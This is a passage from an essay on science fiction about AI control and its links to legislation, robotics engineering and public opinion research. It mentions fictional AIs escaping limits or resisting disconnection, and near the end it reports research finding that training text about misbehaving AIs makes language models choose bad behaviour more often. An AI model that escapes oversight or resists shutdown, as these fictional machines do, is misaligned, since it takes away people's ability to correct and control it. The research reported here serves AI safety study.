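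Legislators have mostly moved the other way. Utah passed a law in 2024 against recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule would have worked against Lem's washing-machine manufacturers, but its text is ordinary liability law and shows no visible sign of his influence.

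### Asimov in the European Parliament

The most prominent use of fiction in a legislative document is in the European Parliament's resolution on civil law rules for robotics, passed on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The preamble opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem and Čapek's robots. The resolution also states that Asimov's Laws must apply to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert the Laws into machine code. A footnote lists the Laws, including the later Zeroth Law about humanity.

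Asimov wrote the Laws for robots, but the European Parliament's resolution explicitly cites them as rules for people, much as Roger Clarke had recommended. Negligence law in most European countries already requires designers not to harm anyone and to prevent harm. Removing the sentence that cites the Laws would have changed no one's obligations, and in any case the resolution only asked the European Commission to propose legislation.

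The resolution's most controversial request was for the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. The request came with proposals for compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of advanced robots. Its purpose was compensation, and the members said nothing about making a robot suffer. The proposed status resembles Adam Link's citizenship, but the resolution did not present it as an idea from fiction.

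In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personhood. They blamed the idea partly on a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction". They offered no evidence that any member had voted for it because of a novel, though the preamble made the accusation easy to make. Their better objection was practical. A robot has no money, so its manufacturer or owner would have to fund its liability, and might use its legal status to limit how much they had to pay.

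The Commission never proposed electronic persons. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that they were unnecessary, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself accepted that AI systems needed no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies and organisations that provide and use AI. A new product liability directive from the same year, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. Neither law mentions Asimov. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

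### The Turing police

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, published in 1984, the same year as Reagan's directive, introduced fiction's best-known agency for policing AI. The Turing police, named after Alan Turing, keep a registry of artificial intelligences and make sure none becomes too clever. One character says that every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead. Officers arrest the hacker Case for helping an AI called Wintermute escape its limits, and Wintermute kills them by taking over nearby machines.

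Gibson's Turing police have advantages over the security officers in 1950s stories. They don't work for the company that owns the AI, they have powers in more than one country, and they treat a human accomplice as part of the threat. The security officers in "Sam Hall" looked for rebels everywhere except among the people who operated the computer. But the Turing police are vulnerable to the AI they are investigating, because they travel to a place where it can control the equipment around them.

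At least one legal proposal can be traced to the idea. In 1996 Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer who later became a judge, proposed a "Turing Registry" in "Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences". He borrowed the registry, including its name, from Gibson's novel but left out the police. Developers would submit a program for testing, pay a premium based on its risk, and receive a certificate. The registry would then compensate anyone the program harmed, without a long argument over whose fault it was. The European Parliament later combined a register with insurance in a similar way, but that doesn't prove its members had read Karnow or Gibson.

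### Engineers who cite the Laws

Roger Clarke reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Engelberger was born in 1925 and the book came out in 1950, so he either read the stories earlier in magazines or was older than he remembered. He later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual, which makes the general claim believable. Asimov therefore probably helped bring one very important engineer into the field, but he did not shape the robot's safeguards, since it was an arm that repeated stored movements and could not distinguish people from objects.

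Clarke goes further and says that the Laws influence the course of robotics, "if only subconsciously", which nobody could test. Explicit attempts to build something like the Laws are more informative. Alan Winfield and colleagues at Bristol made one in 2014, with a small robot that predicted the results of its possible actions. It reliably stopped another robot, which stood in for a human, from falling into a hole. When two "humans" were in danger at once, it hesitated so long in 14 of 33 trials that both fell in. It was caught between two equal demands of the First Law, as the robot in "Runaround" was caught between the Second and Third Laws.

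Google DeepMind cited Asimov in January 2024 when it described AutoRT, a system in which language models choose tasks for office robots. The engineers gave the models a "Robot Constitution", a list of rules partly inspired by the Three Laws, beginning with the rule against injuring a human. They also made the robots stop automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and had a human supervisor with a physical off switch keep every working robot in sight, so safety didn't depend on the rules alone.

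For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model recall important decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and generate 9,056 test questions about similar situations. The fictional machines' choices agreed with human judgements only 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model's answers agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when the researchers also gave it a constitution they had generated from the stories.

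In this case the stories had a direct effect, because the questions and rules would not exist without them. The low score for fictional machines means little, since writers choose to depict the moments when things go wrong. The high score for real models also needs caution, because picking the right answer to a question about a spaceship shows that a model can identify the answer people want, as Nestor 10 could.

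### HAL, Colossus and Asimov in the debate of 2026

Few documented links connect these stories to the current argument about overseeing AI. No clear example has been found since July 2026 of an official, an AI company or a prominent critic using HAL, Colossus or the Three Laws to argue for or against a particular kind of oversight. Such examples may well exist but have gone unnoticed, because a remark about HAL in a hearing or an interview seldom makes a headline. A shared name alone is poor evidence of influence. "Colossus" was also the name of the British codebreaking computer that Good worked with during the war, and its existence was still secret when Jones published his novel.

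In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that AI models learn from vast amounts of text, including many stories about AIs rebelling, and that this might lead them to expect themselves to rebel. He offered this as one possible way for a model to go wrong, and he named no particular story from the 1950s or 1960s.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested a related idea the same month in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly made a model more likely to choose bad behaviour in tests, and adding documents about AIs behaving well cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. The researchers generated the added documents for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that "Watchbird" or *Colossus* has affected any model.

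## What surveys and experiments show about fiction and public opinion

Marcia Ascher suspected in 1962 that the public worried more than science-fiction writers did about machines taking over, but her evidence was a single newspaper editorial. Researchers have since asked the public directly. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the population of the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI read one-sentence descriptions of eight possible futures, taken from earlier work by Cave and Dihal that paired four hopes about AI with four fears. One pair, both halves of which Jones's Colossus fulfils, is the hope for stronger defences and the fear of an "uprising", in which the defences turn on their owners.

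About 44 per cent of respondents had come across the uprising idea in the media or in conversation. It worried 45 per cent and excited 7 per cent, while 30 per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. These figures are harder to interpret because the respondents never saw the word "uprising". They read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and somebody could agree with that without expecting a revolt. The answers also don't show whether people had picked the idea up from a film, a newspaper, a colleague or somewhere else.

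### Viewing habits and opinions

A survey taken at one moment can compare what people watch with what they think, but it can't show whether the viewing or the opinions came first. People who already find intelligent machines exciting or alarming may choose to watch films about them.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, partly addressed this problem by using a nationally representative American panel to track how the same people's opinions changed during 2020. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. Whether watching science fiction was associated with a change in support depended on what else people did, such as following the news or talking about technology. The researchers had expected something like this, because 55 per cent of the news coverage at the time presented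 AI as progress and only 33 per cent presented it as a danger that might get out of control. People who often read about useful robots may find it easier to dismiss a dangerous one in a film.

A panel is better than a single survey, but something else, such as a job that involves computers, could still explain both the news reading and the growing support. Support for AI is also a fairly indirect measure of what people think about controlling it, since a person could be enthusiastic about AI and still want every machine to have an off switch.

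Some recent studies ask people whether films have influenced them. Negi, Negi and colleagues surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India for a 2026 paper, and 67.5 per cent called science-fiction films a primary influence on how they saw AI. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one university and because people aren't good at knowing what has influenced them. A Hungarian review of the English-language research up to 2025, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concluded that the genre's effect on non-experts is complex and depends heavily on context. That seems right, though reviewers would be likely to conclude the same from any set of small and inconsistent results.

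### Reminding people of killer robots

Researchers can be more confident about cause and effect in an experiment, because they decide who sees what. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one in 2018 and described it for the website Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, were calling the weapons "killer robots". Opponents accused the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten the public.

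Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had fiction in mind when they gave their opinions. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile than a neutral description did.

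Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made no difference to support for a ban, and had concluded that people fear these weapons because the weapons are frightening. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers.

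The result for the whole sample rules out a large effect but not a small one. With about 500 people in each half, a difference of less than roughly six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily have gone undetected. A list of titles is also very little exposure to fiction, and most of the people who didn't get the reminder had presumably heard of the Terminator anyway. The devoted viewers chose to watch the films, so their greater opposition may have other causes. The reminder's effect on them is better evidence because its timing was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who compare several groups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

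Brewer and colleagues summarise a later experiment, led by Brewer's colleague James Bingaman, that also used a representative American sample. Some participants read a passage presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Some also saw pictures of either helpful robots or menacing film AIs such as Skynet, the defence computer that tries to exterminate humanity in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. The pictures made no difference by themselves. Support for AI was highest among people who saw a friendly picture with the hopeful text and lowest among those who saw a menacing picture with the warning.

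The two experiments had fairly consistent results. A reminder of a frightening film seems to have little effect on most people, but it can have some added effect when they are already reading a warning or know the genre well. Neither experiment had people read or watch a whole story, as they normally would. Young and Carpenter came closer to the question of control, since the dispute over autonomous weapons is largely about whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill.

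Ordinary argument can apparently change people's opinions about AI a good deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about whether AI could destroy humanity. The median estimate of this risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards, and the estimates of people who knew less about the subject changed more. An audience that starts at 50 per cent is hardly typical, and people may adjust their answers out of deference to a speaker. Still, the result makes it less likely that the fiction experiments found so little effect because people don't change their minds about AI.

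### What sixty students could imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked whether fiction limits what people can imagine, rather than what they believe. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of them studying a STEM subject. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

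Students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships. About a third of them at some point just named a film ("Like the Matrix!") and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare and less housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to borrow from.

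Yet only two of the students thought science fiction was highly realistic. Six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest thought it exaggerated something true. The students tended to put the worst scenarios one or two centuries away. By the second round of interviews, they were relying more on their own experience with chatbots and talking more about misinformation and jobs.

Fifty of the 60 people interviewed in Budapest brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it themselves during the interview. Very few of Young and Carpenter's respondents gave science fiction as a reason for opposing autonomous weapons, which Young and Carpenter took as a sign that it wasn't the cause. The Budapest interviews complicate that argument because they suggest that people can draw on films without counting them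 as an influence. But mentioning a film doesn't show that it persuaded someone, since anyone who has to describe a robot uprising on the spot will probably use the first example that comes to mind.

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative, so these numbers can't be generalised, but two of their observations deserve a larger test. A few students disliked the negativity of the films so much that they became more positive about AI. The researchers also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. If so, *2001* could make it harder to persuade people that a computer might resist disconnection, because they would think of HAL and dismiss the idea as fiction.

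### HAL or the Terminator?

None of these studies isolates the effect of fiction from the 1950s and 1960s. Young and Carpenter asked about Hollywood hits and franchises. The Budapest students mostly cited *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and the television series *Black Mirror*. In the British survey, only 14 people mentioned fiction in their written answers, and every specific work they named was a film or a television series. Six named *A.I.*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*. Of these, only *Star Trek* began in this period, and the two people who named it could just as easily have meant one of the later series.

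Brewer and colleagues call HAL Hollywood's foundational portrayal of AI, but they were commenting on film history and did not measure this. HAL may well have influenced the film-makers who influenced the students, but a survey of viewing habits could not detect it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If that is possible, someone who has never seen *2001* could have absorbed HAL in the same way, from jokes and other films. A researcher who compared people who had seen *2001* with people who hadn't would then find no difference.

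An experiment with a forgotten story would work better. Researchers could give Sheckley's "Watchbird" to half of a group who had never heard of it and a story without machines to the other half. A month later, they could ask everybody who should be able to shut down a learning machine, and how. This would measure the story's effect on readers now, but not its effect on readers of *Galaxy* in 1953, who had never used a computer.

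### Does fiction distract people from present harms?

The best-known statement of this worry is the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, from December 2018. It came out of the AI Narratives project, which the Society ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Cave works. More than 150 academics, journalists, politicians and others attended four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. The report warns that false fears may misdirect public debate and lead policymakers to regulate the wrong things. People worried about humanoid robots may overlook biased decisions, loss of privacy and unreliable digital systems, which are harder to turn into a gripping story.

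The report records what experts thought and what they had learned from earlier disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. It doesn't measure the effect of any story on its audience. It says that stories inspire researchers and help people debate alternative futures, which makes it less hostile to fiction than some readers have assumed. Some participants also thought that fear of nuclear accidents had helped the industry take safety seriously.

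Some evidence supports the complaint. Emilia Javorsky is from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from new technology. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that when the group first discussed AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The bad futures the Budapest students described were also mostly remote and spectacular, especially before ChatGPT was released.

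To show that fiction distracts people, though, a researcher would have to find that thinking about robot uprisings makes them care less about bias or jobs. None of these studies tested that. The British survey gives a reason to doubt it, because the fear of depending too much on machines and losing jobs and relationships to them was better known (55 per cent) and worried more people (51 per cent) than the fear of an uprising.

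Defenders of fiction reply that it lets people think about a case before they have to deal with it. A novelist, however, can present only one version of the case and decides how it turns out. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes a systematic approach in which researchers would simulate a technology that does not exist yet, assign participants at random to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. For instance, one version of M-5 might express guilt over the people it had killed and another might not, and participants would decide whether to repair or destroy it.

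Rahwan and his colleagues admit that there are serious doubts about the validity of such experiments, which they think is why many scientists have avoided them. People may predict their own behaviour badly when the machine is imaginary. The researchers suggest making simulations more immersive and limiting which technologies are studied. This would help but can't remove the problem completely while the technology is hypothetical.

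### The wish to punish a machine

Legal scholars disagree about whether a court could sensibly punish an AI. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports two online studies, with about 3,500 participants in total, in which Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked the public about harm done by AI systems and robots. Participants held the machines moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish them, but did not believe that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. Most were also unwilling to let a machine own property or have independence, which the researchers regard as preconditions for legal punishment.

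The participants did think that machines could learn from their mistakes. But they had in mind something closer to Turing's training signal than to a criminal sentence, and Lima and colleagues point out that legal punishment wouldn't reprogram a machine.

These answers may be less contradictory than they seem, because people can want a penalty while knowing that it would achieve nothing. They sometimes kick a broken vending machine without thinking about whether it has feelings. But asking people how much a machine deserves punishment may also give them the idea. Someone who would never have thought of punishing a computer might still choose a number above zero when given a scale.

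It would help if other teams had repeated the work. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research and called it scant. They describe no replication of Lima's studies, and urge others to build on them. The other experiments in their review approach the subject from different directions:

- Ferdig and Mishra had people share money with a computer program. When participants discovered that it had given them an unfair share, they would sacrifice some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.
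- Stuart and Kneer found that people who said a robot "knew" it would cause harm meant this literally, not as a figure of speech.
- Waytz and colleagues described an accident involving a self-driving car and asked whether the engineer deserved to be "punished" and whether the car deserved to be "destroyed".

The money experiment is especially useful because it measured what people did, and they paid for their revenge. But the stakes were low, and a quick reaction to an unfair split is weak evidence of how a bereaved family would feel about a medical AI. The question about the car doesn't distinguish between people who want it destroyed as punishment and people who only want it off the road. Bowman's disconnection of HAL is ambiguous in the same way.

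Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which a court punishes a developer but the victims still feel that the real culprit has escaped. Deleting the AI might not satisfy them either, because there is evidence that people don't regard being switched off as harmful in itself. Their review opens with the cover of the December 1957 *Galaxy* and uses Asimov's "Galley Slave" to illustrate science fiction's interest in AI crime. In that story the robot is innocent and nobody punishes it. The review doesn't cite any experiment on whether such stories make readers more or less eager to punish machines.

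### Stories that machines read

Fiction might also affect the machines directly, through the text that developers use to train language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raised the concern that Amodei expressed in 2026, but about any text predicting that AI will be hard to control, not only stories. It suggested filtering out such text, though this could make the model less capable in general, and proposed keeping a separate, more heavily guarded model for safety research. The experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which added documents about well-behaved AIs led models to make better choices, used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The effect weakened but did not disappear after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. The experiment isolates the effect of the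 text much better than any study of people can, because the researchers could train one model with the added documents and another without them, while nobody can find a large group of adults who have never heard of a robot uprising.
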